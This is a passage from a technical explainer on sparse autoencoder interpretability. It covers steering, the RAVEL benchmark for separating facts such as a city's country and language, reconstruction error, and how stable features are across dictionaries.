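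A model can also respond in the same way to very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoder features with the logit lens, which steers along directions calculated from the model's output vocabulary. For the same topic, the two methods pushed the activation in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both made the model mention it. So even if a push along some direction produces text about yoga, the model may not normally use that direction to represent yoga.

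Turning a feature down where it naturally fires is a better test of how the model normally uses it, because this removes something the model produced itself. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. The model normally continued with "100% Arabica coffee". With the coffee feature suppressed, it wrote "100% natural" and went on to discuss vitamins and protein. The feature seems to have contributed to the original answer. A similar test for Paris would suppress the Eiffel Tower feature on the City of Light prompt and check whether "Paris" becomes less likely. If it doesn't, the model can give the answer without that feature.

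Successful steering doesn't show that a feature's label is complete, because the effect can change with the strength. Ronge and colleagues steered the only tennis feature in layer 16 with the prompt "My favorite sport is". Without steering, the model chose baseball. At a low setting it switched to soccer, and it wrote about tennis only when that setting was doubled. Someone who tried only the lower setting might have labelled the feature "sports". The Eiffel Tower feature may also have a broader effect than its label suggests, since the steering that made Llama call itself a metal structure may have given its business ideas only a French flavour.

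## Are "in France" and "speaks French" separate features?

The measured features don't seem to divide facts about Paris as neatly as the City of Light picture suggests. The one labelled "France, Paris, French things" seems to cover both the country and the language. If each fact had its own feature, one could change the country a model places Paris in without changing the language it gives for Parisians. A more direct test is to change one fact inside the model and check whether the other stays the same.

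*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard version of this test. Its dataset covers five kinds of entity and lists several attributes for each kind. It includes 3,552 cities, whose attributes are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

### Moving Paris to Japan

The test uses interchange interventions, in which researchers run a model on one prompt but replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. For example, they run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", encode the activation at "Tokyo" and record the feature strengths. They then run the model on a prompt about Paris and replace some of the feature strengths at "Paris" with Tokyo's. Finally, they decode the result and put it back into the model, which completes the sentence.

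Unlike the steering experiments, copying values doesn't push any feature beyond its natural range, because the model produced every copied value. The combination of values may still be unusual, since no real city is both in Japan and French-speaking.

A mask determines which features to copy. It gives each feature a number m, and the feature's new strength is:

new strength = (1 − m) × strength for Paris + m × strength for Tokyo

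The feature takes Tokyo's value if m is 1 and keeps Paris's value if m is 0. In most of the experiments below, the researchers learn the mask from examples. They start with values between 0 and 1, adjust them to make the intended answers more likely, and gradually force each one to 0 or 1. They don't use the features' labels, and the same mask has to work for every pair of cities.

Here is how a perfect mask for the country would work, with invented strengths.

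| Feature | Paris | Tokyo | m | Paris after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In France | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In Japan | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Speaks French | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Speaks Japanese | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital city | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL scores the two results separately:

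- The cause score is how often the chosen attribute changes to the other city's value.
- The isolation score is how often the remaining attributes keep their original values, averaged over those attributes.
- The disentangle score is the average of the cause and isolation scores.

Suppose the dictionary had only one feature for everything French and one for everything Japanese. Copying both would make the model answer "Japan" and "Japanese", for a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Copying neither would make it answer "France" and "French", for a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. The disentangle score is 0.5 in both cases, so a score near 0.5 may mean the features don't separate the two facts at all.

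A high score also wouldn't fully confirm that "in France" and "speaks French" each have their own feature. The mask can select hundreds of features, so it could succeed even if no single feature stood for the country.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran an early test on four published autoencoders. GPT-2 small knows little geography, so they put five worked examples in each prompt. They kept only cities that were a single token and whose country and continent the model knew, which left 40. They then tried to change the country without changing the continent, and the reverse. If the values come from Tokyo, the correct answers are:

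| Features copied from Tokyo | "Paris is a city in the country of" | "Paris is a city in the continent of" |
|---|---|---|
| Country features | Japan | Europe |
| Continent features | France | Asia |

They compared the autoencoders with two other ways of dividing up the activation. The simpler one learns a mask over the individual numbers in the activation, which they call neurons. The other, distributed alignment search (DAS), rotates the activation onto new axes. DAS is supervised: it adjusts the rotation until copying certain axes from Tokyo to Paris produces the right answers. Unlike the autoencoders, it is therefore trained for exactly this task.

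These are the disentangle scores, as percentages, for changing the country while keeping the continent.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI's TopK autoencoder | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's standard autoencoder | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo's two autoencoders | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

Only OpenAI's autoencoder did about as well as the neurons, and none came close to DAS. Changing the continent instead gave similar results.

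Even the scores of around 70 may not reflect any separation between country and continent. In layer 1, the neuron mask copied 89 per cent of the neurons to change the country, but only 12 per cent to change the continent. In both tasks, the model gave the right country at least 96 per cent of the time, but the right continent less than half the time. Copying every neuron in the country task and none in the continent task would give about the same result if nearly half of the pairs of cities shared a continent. OpenAI's autoencoder scored almost the same, with 95 per cent for country and 51 for continent in the country task, and 97 and 49 in the continent task.

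To change the country, the mask for OpenAI's autoencoder copied about 70 per cent of the active features. Chaudhary and Geiger didn't penalise large masks, so a smaller set of features might have worked as well. Even so, the result doesn't look like one feature representing one fact.

When the researchers inserted an autoencoder's reconstruction without copying anything from another city, the model lost some of its knowledge of the cities. With OpenAI's autoencoder, the model kept 95 per cent of that knowledge at layer 1 and about 90 per cent at layer 5. With Bloom's, it kept only about half at layer 1. Poor reconstruction, rather than mixed-up features, therefore explains part of the gap between these autoencoders and DAS. One of Apollo's autoencoders left almost no knowledge at layer 1, which is hard to reconcile with its disentangle score of 59.

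The autoencoders' lower scores can't be explained by GPT-2 storing country and continent inseparably, because DAS changed one without the other about 94 per cent of the time. Separate directions therefore exist, and an autoencoder with features along those directions could have done equally well.

However, the same 40 cities appeared in both the training and the test pairs. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers, which may be enough for DAS to fit each city separately. The high score shows that country and continent are separable for these cities, but a general direction for "country" should also work for cities that were not in the training pairs.

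### Country and language

Huang and colleagues had already tested new cities, with language as one of the attributes. They used Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, and trained their own 16,384-feature autoencoders on Wikipedia sentences that mention the entities. They also extended DAS so that its training rewarded isolation as well as cause. The table shows the results, in per cent, for three of the six attributes on cities that were not in the training data.

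| Attribute to change | Autoencoder: cause | Autoencoder: isolation | Extended DAS: cause | Extended DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |

The autoencoder again tended to change too much or too little. Copying its language features almost never changed the language, so the high isolation score means little. Across all six city attributes, the autoencoder's disentangle score was 52.8, and the extended DAS scored 73.4.

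The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoder because Huang and colleagues used a classifier to choose features that predict the attribute, instead of learning a mask from the swaps. The steering experiments showed that features that detect a concept well don't necessarily control it.

The researchers could separate language from continent, but not language from country, even with the extended DAS. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble with these same pairs, so better feature selection might not solve the problem.

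This is not visible in the isolation score of 82.7 for country, because that score is an average over the five other attributes. A method that preserved the language only 14 per cent of the time, but the other four attributes every time, would score 82.8.

One possible explanation is that the model derives the language from the country. If its later layers go from Paris to France to French, changing the country to Japan should also change the model's answer for the language to Japanese. This would count as a failure in RAVEL even if the copied features represented the country perfectly. Models do sometimes chain facts this way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but nobody has shown that Llama 2 does so for languages.

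Another possibility is that the two facts are separate elsewhere in the model. Huang and colleagues changed only the activation at the last token of the city's name, one layer at a time. Whether two facts about Paris are separate can depend on the layer. For the country directions found by the extended DAS, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

For Llama 2, then, there is better evidence that "in Europe" and "speaks French" are separate than that "in France" and "speaks French" are.

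### Seven designs on Gemma 2 2B

These early autoencoders were small or poorly trained by later standards. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 new ones, in seven designs, for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, and compared them on eight measures, including RAVEL.

For RAVEL, they used the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. They kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which Gemma was most accurate. They learned each mask from 7,000 examples and tested it on another 3,000. Half of the training examples rewarded changing the chosen attribute, and half rewarded preserving the other attributes.

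Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries, separated facts best of all the designs when between about 40 and 200 features were active. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty did worst. Matryoshka autoencoders were behind TopK and BatchTopK at reconstruction, so an autoencoder that reproduces activations more accurately doesn't necessarily separate facts better.

Matryoshka autoencoders probably lead partly because nesting reduces feature absorption. In the invented example, an Eiffel Tower feature has absorbed France. Copying Tokyo's value for the France feature would leave France in the activation, because the Eiffel Tower feature also includes it. Copying Tokyo's value for the Eiffel Tower feature as well would remove France, but might also change other facts about Paris.

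Absorption can't be the whole explanation, though. *C²R* (2026) describes a change to BatchTopK autoencoder training that reduces both absorption and feature splitting but leaves the RAVEL score about the same.

Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 active features, above the usual range of 20 to 200. Matryoshka autoencoders often lost their lead when more than 200 features were active. The researchers suggest that a tight limit on active features forces several concepts into each one. A short list of features for Paris is easier to read, but if they are right, its entries are more likely to combine facts that the model can separate.

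When they changed features in other tests, they typically added the reconstruction error back afterwards. They left it out in RAVEL because adding it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. The error comes from the original activation for Paris, so it may still contain some information about France, which would work against the swap.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the extended DAS together with a mask to serve as a ceiling, and it scored 0.87. Because it has more to learn, they gave it ten passes through the training data, compared with two for the autoencoders' masks.

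The ceiling shows that Gemma's attributes are mostly separable, but not that country and language are separable from each other. A method that always changed these two together, but was otherwise perfect, would have an isolation score of 0.5 for each, because changing either one would leave only one of the two other attributes unchanged. Its disentangle score would be 0.75 for each of them and 1 for the other four attributes. If all six count equally, the average is about 0.92, which is higher than the ceiling. We would need the scores for each pair of attributes to answer the question about Paris.

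### How far to trust the scores

Autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B now typically score a little over 0.7. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features from layer 12 and got an average disentangle score of 0.706. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for newly trained autoencoders at the same layer. Both results are a little over halfway from 0.5 to the ceiling.

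The disentangle score hardly changed between Chanin's runs (standard deviation 0.001), while the cause score varied much more (0.019). Since the disentangle score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, isolation must have fallen when cause rose. The balance between the two apparently differed from run to run with the masks, so a single run is enough to compare two dictionaries' disentangle scores but not their cause scores.

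A test can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some other tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, but couldn't check RAVEL this way because it needs a real language model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders with ones that could not freely change their random starting directions. With at least 160 active features, normal BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.72 to 0.74. Those with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, while those whose directions had to stay fairly close to their starting points reached 0.78.

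Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good RAVEL score can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The result for the third group supports this conclusion, but those directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for considerable learning. The completely random directions are a cleaner test, and their scores exceeded 0.5 by less than half as much as the normal autoencoders' scores did. Learning the directions therefore helps, but the mask can apparently achieve some separation with almost any large dictionary, because it can select from tens of thousands of directions.

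More training data doesn't seem to help much. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641.

The gap between autoencoders and supervised methods also appears outside geography. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran similar swaps on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS was the best method overall, and autoencoder features were no better than neurons. One test copied the position of the correct option from one multiple-choice question to another. Averaged over layers, Gemma 2 2B then gave the intended answer 77 per cent of the time with DAS, 63 per cent with a mask over neurons and 51 per cent with a mask over autoencoder features.

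Training DAS requires the right answer to every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, avoid this by training on the model's own answers. Researchers supply only a list of possible answers, such as the names of countries, and a rule for how a swap should change the model's choice. On RAVEL, this method did worse than DAS in every comparison, but better than the other published methods in all but one. They attribute the gap with DAS to the model's probabilities, which are spread thinly over the possible answers in RAVEL and so give a weaker training signal.

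## How much of the activation do the features leave out?

A list such as "Eiffel Tower, France, French language, capital city, Seine" looks like a complete account of an activation. But an autoencoder's reconstruction only comes close to the original, so the full statement is:

activation = constant vector + active features + error

The error is a vector with as many numbers as the activation. It has no label, and lists of features leave it out, even though it may contain information the model needs. In GPT-2 small, for example, replacing activations with one autoencoder's reconstructions removed about half of the model's knowledge of cities.

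### Two measures of the error

Google DeepMind measures the error in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction with a crude guess, the average activation:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − average activation‖²

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that is no better than the crude guess has an FVU of 1.

The second measure is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For each token, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If the average loss rises by 0.1, the model typically assigns the correct token about 10 per cent less probability than before.

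The two measures can disagree. Suppose an activation consists of four perpendicular directions: France at strength 7, the Eiffel Tower at 4, the French language at 4, and "name a capital" at 3. Its squared length is 49 + 16 + 16 + 9 = 90. Suppose also that the average activation is zero and that the model is choosing between "Paris" and "France" as the next word. Only the "name a capital" direction affects the choice, and each unit of its strength adds 1 to the logit for "Paris". The probability of "Paris" is then e³ / (e³ + 1), or 95 per cent.

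| Reconstruction | Squared error | Share left out | Probability of "Paris" | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0% | 95% | 0.05 |
| France at 4 instead of 7 | 9 | 10% | 95% | 0.05 |
| "Name a capital" missing | 9 | 10% | 50% | 0.69 |

Both flawed reconstructions leave out 10 per cent, but the first does no harm, while the second leaves the model guessing.

It is also unclear how much reconstruction errors harm the model's predictions relative to their size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the loss more than a random change of the same size. Later work found no such difference when the random change was made in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Perhaps models are more sensitive to changes that resemble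 a change of content.

Percentages from different papers may not be comparable. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides the squared error by the activation's squared length, without first subtracting the average activation. If the average accounted for four-fifths of that squared length, an FVU of 20 per cent would be an error of only 4 per cent by this measure.

### A tenth of GPT-4's compute

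OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) gives the best-known figure for how much the error worsens a model's performance. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from its 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model did only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss from using the reconstruction with the rise from replacing the whole activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well.

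Figures from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) show the same problem in a smaller model. One autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B recovered 95.2 per cent of the loss but still raised the model's loss by 0.353, which implies that the comparison case raised it by about 7.4. Although 0.353 is small beside 7.4, it means the model typically gave the right token 30 per cent less probability.

For both Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reported how much the model's loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation. This avoids the misleading comparison with setting the activation to zero, although a rise in loss is harder to picture than a cut in training compute to a tenth.

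### Short lists and accurate ones

An autoencoder can reduce its error by using more features, but the longer list is harder to read. The paper *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* evaluates autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the table gives the rise in loss for each.

| Design | Active features | 4,000-feature dictionary | 16,000 | 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | about 20 | 0.579 | 0.450 | 0.378 |
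| TopK | 20 | 0.521 | 0.353 | 0.276 |
| ReLU | about 80 | 0.526 | 0.341 | 0.246 |

The ReLU autoencoders needed about four times as many active features to do roughly as well as the TopK ones. Going from the smallest TopK dictionary to the largest cut the rise in loss by almost half, but cut the squared error by only a quarter.

JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope, did worse than TopK here, but it did at least as well in Google DeepMind's own comparison. Dead features may explain the difference. In the largest dictionaries, only 22 per cent of JumpReLU features fired on the test text, compared with 90 per cent of TopK features. Gemma Scope's autoencoders may therefore do better than the result in the first row.

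The Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders compared earlier on Gemma 2 2B left out 30 and 28 per cent of the variance, respectively, with about 40 active features. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. The shortening alone would account for little of the error, because a vector that points in the right direction but is 10 per cent too short has a squared error of only 1 per cent of the original's squared length.

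When McDougall and colleagues tested Gemma Scope 2 on the 1B model, more active features and larger dictionaries improved reconstructions but had little effect on automatic interpretability scores. At Alibaba, He and colleagues compared targets of 80 and 160 active features on Qwen3 models. The higher target hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. The additional features apparently represented small parts of the activation that mattered for the output, like "name a capital" in the invented case.

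### How features get onto a list

A list of five features shows only a tenth of the active features when there are 50, as in Llama Scope, and a thirtieth when there are 150, the highest target in Gemma Scope 2. Someone has chosen which five to show, and that choice can change what the activation seems to be about.

The simplest rule is to show the strongest features. This works for describing the activation because leaving out a strong feature usually adds more error than leaving out a weak one. Gao and colleagues tested the rule by keeping only the strongest features of a trained TopK autoencoder. The reconstruction improved steadily as they kept more features, up to the number used in training, but keeping many more than that made it worse. A list of the strongest five is therefore a rough version of the full reconstruction.

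But the strongest features may not be the ones that determine the answer. In the invented example, the three strongest features are for France, the Eiffel Tower and the French language, and none of them affects the choice between "Paris" and "France". Ranking by strength can also put features that are active on nearly every input near the top.

Another rule ranks features by their effect on a particular prediction. Google DeepMind multiplied each active feature's strength by an estimate of how much its direction raises the logit of the correct next token. When more features were active, the effect was spread over more of them, especially in the residual stream, so a short list may miss much of the effect even when ranked this way. The features in the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt were also selected by their effect on the prediction.

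Ranking features by strength shows what the activation contains, while ranking them by effect shows what leads to a particular answer. Neither list includes the error unless someone adds it as a separate entry.

### Where errors cost the most

In both Gemma Scope releases, the unexplained variance was roughly the same for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. But the loss consistently rose most for the residual stream.

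Google DeepMind's explanation is that all later layers depend on the residual stream for information from earlier ones, while a single MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of it. Suppose an MLP's output has 1 per cent of the residual stream's squared length. An autoencoder that misses 20 per cent of that output introduces an error of only 0.2 per cent of the stream's squared length, while one that misses 20 per cent of the stream itself introduces an error a hundred times as large. The City of Light picture is presumably about everything the model holds at one point, so the residual stream is the natural place to look for it, but errors there also have the largest effect.

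In the Qwen3 models, by contrast, He and colleagues found that autoencoders for attention outputs recovered the models' performance least well. They trained these autoencoders on activations taken after the attention layer's final multiplication, while Google DeepMind used activations from before it, so the two results may not measure quite the same thing.

The error also depends on the text. Among the kinds of text that Google DeepMind tested, the first Gemma Scope did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of proceedings from the European Parliament. Google DeepMind suspects the Europarl result is due to the autoencoders having learned from mostly English text. A list of features for "The City of Light is" may therefore be more complete than one for its French translation, even from the same autoencoder. Europarl combines several languages, though,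 so the result doesn't show how large the difference would be for French alone.

The reconstruction error also depends on the length of the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero at the start of a passage and rose quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then kept rising more slowly. Google DeepMind's published averages come from passages of 1,024 tokens, so they may overstate the error for a prompt as short as the City of Light one.

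### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Part of the error comes from concepts that have no feature. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, always at strength 1. Without a feature for it, the autoencoder has a squared error of 1 on each of those tokens, while with a feature the loss is only the sparsity penalty, λ. Adding the feature therefore reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ), so a dictionary with limited space should learn common concepts first.

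This fits what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied several groups of concepts, including cities, and found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. Paris is common enough to have features in many dictionaries, but a small French town may have none. Whatever the model represents about the town must then be covered by more general features or left in the error. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

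### Concepts that form a circle

Concepts that need more than one direction may also cause error. The best-known example is the days of the week, which Engels and others found arranged in a circle in two open models.

Seven features, one for each day, could still reconstruct the seven points exactly, and the circle would then add nothing to the error. But a list containing "Tuesday" wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday on the circle.

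The problem is worse when every point on the circle is possible. If only one feature could be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions would leave out 18 per cent of the squared length on average, eight would leave out 5 per cent, and 24 only 0.6 per cent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on a circle and found that they divided it into arcs, with features for each arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features.

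They worry that common concepts of this kind could use up the dictionary's features. In their model, the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n features reduce the loss on a concept to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, a dictionary of N features represents a number of concepts proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large would represent only about six times as many concepts. In one simulation, where only the most common concept behaved this way, a dictionary of 100 million features represented just 3 million concepts.

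However, the autoencoders stopped dividing up the shape early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. Real concepts may well vary this way, because a model can represent something more or less strongly. Michaud and colleagues don't know the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's concepts, so they leave open whether the problem occurs in practice.

### Error that remains in larger dictionaries

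If the error came only from missing directions, a large enough dictionary should remove nearly all of it. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements on GPT-4 fitted much better if part of the error never went away. In their formula, the share that remains with k active features, however large the dictionary, is:

e^−1.32 × k^−0.085

With 128 active features, the floor is about 18 per cent. The full formula predicts an error of about 23 per cent for a dictionary of 16 million features, so most of that error would remain however large the dictionary became. Doubling the number of active features would lower the floor by only about 6 per cent. These figures extrapolate from the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained, and the formula applies only when few features are active. The figures suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that is hard to describe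 with a few directions.

Engels and colleagues tried to separate this kind of error from error caused by missing features. If Montmartre had a direction in the model but no feature in the dictionary, the error would include that direction multiplied by its strength. The strength is roughly a dot product with the activation, so a linear formula could predict this part of the error from the activation. Error that no linear formula can predict is less likely to come from missing features.

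They tested this on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the formula on some and checking it on the rest. It predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of what the features leave out. The unpredictable part changed little as long as the number of active features stayed about the same. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 16,000 features, with about 60 active, the two parts were already about equal.

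Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences support the distinction between the two parts, but they are too small to show that the unpredictable part contains no undiscovered features. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not just harmless noise.

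### Attempts to reduce it

A better encoder reduces the error only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept Gemma Scope's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search that chose the same number of active features and set their strengths. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Features from the preceding attention and MLP layers could predict up to about 10 per cent of the total error, so features at one point in the model capture some of what is missing at another.

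*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* tested a new design that made little difference to the loss. With 20 active features and a dictionary of 16,000, the version that started from TopK raised the loss by 0.361, compared with 0.353 for TopK.

For some of the autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. In the invented example, this would favour keeping "name a capital" over getting the strength of France exactly right. The extra stage can make the remaining error less harmful without reducing how much of the activation is left out, so a list of features could become a better guide to the answer.

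## Does a different dictionary find the same features?

If "France" is a unit that the model itself uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too. Researchers have tested this by changing the dictionary's size, the random directions that training starts from, and the training text. Some features reappear after each change, but many do not.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal list of units as unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that every method arrives at the same list, and atomic means that nobody can break a unit into smaller ones. The paper argues that the features of sparse autoencoders are neither complete nor atomic.

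### Larger dictionaries

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features in place of a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text.

This kind of splitting does little harm. If a France feature split into one for French cities and one for everything else French, we could add the two together to recover the France feature. But larger dictionaries also contain features with no counterpart in smaller ones.

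Leask and colleagues separated the two cases with a method they call stitching. They add one feature from a large dictionary to a small one and check the reconstruction. If it improves, the feature carries information that the small dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the small dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

They applied this to eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's squared error was 3.29 on texts where this feature fires and 2.70 on other texts. The second smallest dictionary's error rose by only half as much, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

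Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one is active. Sparsity favours the nine-feature dictionary, although "blue" and "square" are simpler concepts than "blue square". Similarly, a large dictionary might have features for French cooking, French cinema and French politics, but none for France.

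### Breaking a feature into parts

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 autoencoder's dictionary. The second autoencoder rewrote each one as a sum of about four directions from a new dictionary of 2,304.

A feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

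The named features can therefore be split further, but the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions. Science, fame and Germany would also fit Max Planck, and some of what distinguishes Einstein may be in the other 45 per cent. The result also does not show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. It might have a separate direction for him that overlaps with the one for scientists so that later layers treat him as a scientist.

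### The same training with a different start

The simplest way to test whether the features are unique is to train a second autoencoder, changing only the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order.

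Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with one in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

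Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between dictionaries. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

These percentages depend on how the dictionaries are trained. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Overlap was also higher for ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

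Features that appeared in more of the dictionaries were easier to interpret on average, but some that appeared in only one also had good labels. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the feature. For example, one feature that appeared in a single dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in another dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

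A larger study suggests that unstable features matter less than stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features added little and mostly responded to rare spellings and other surface forms.

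The unstable features also tended to lie in the same regions of activation space in every run, though their directions differed. For example, one run might divide French place names by ending and another by first letter, but both would cover the same part of the activation. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable autoencoders by pooling distinct features from several runs, without losing explained variance.

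The Gemma Scope dictionaries can't provide independent evidence on this question. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that the dictionaries all started from the same random seed. If two of them have similar features, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### Why "France" can fall silent on Paris

Even when a dictionary has a France feature, feature absorption can stop it from firing on Paris, as happened with the Eiffel Tower in the invented example. We can count active features to work out how much this lowers the training loss.

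Suppose 100 activations involve France, and 20 of these also involve Paris. France and Paris have perpendicular directions, F and P, each with strength 1 when present. The 20 activations that involve Paris are then F + P, and the other 80 are F.

The natural dictionary has one feature with direction F and another with direction P, and it reconstructs all 100 activations perfectly. Both features fire on each of the 20 Paris activations, and one fires on each of the other 80, so the total is 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 active features.

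Now we add the France direction to the Paris feature. The feature's new direction is halfway between F and P, and at a strength of √2, about 1.41, it produces F + P without the France feature. The encoder row for France becomes F − P, whose dot product is 1 with F and 0 with F + P. The France feature is therefore inactive on Paris, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

| Dictionary | Active features | Sum of strengths | Total squared error |
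|---|---|---|---|
| Separate France and Paris features | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| The same, but only one feature may fire at a time | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Paris feature has absorbed France | 100 | 108 | 0 |

Absorption therefore lowers the loss under every sparsity rule. An L0 penalty depends on the first column and an L1 penalty on the second. With TopK and k = 1, the version with separate features omits either France or Paris 20 times, while the absorbed version has no error.

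Training can also reach this state gradually. If the Paris feature absorbs half of the France direction, the feature strengths on a Paris activation add up to 1.62, compared with 2 for separate features and 1.41 for full absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves for a similar case that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

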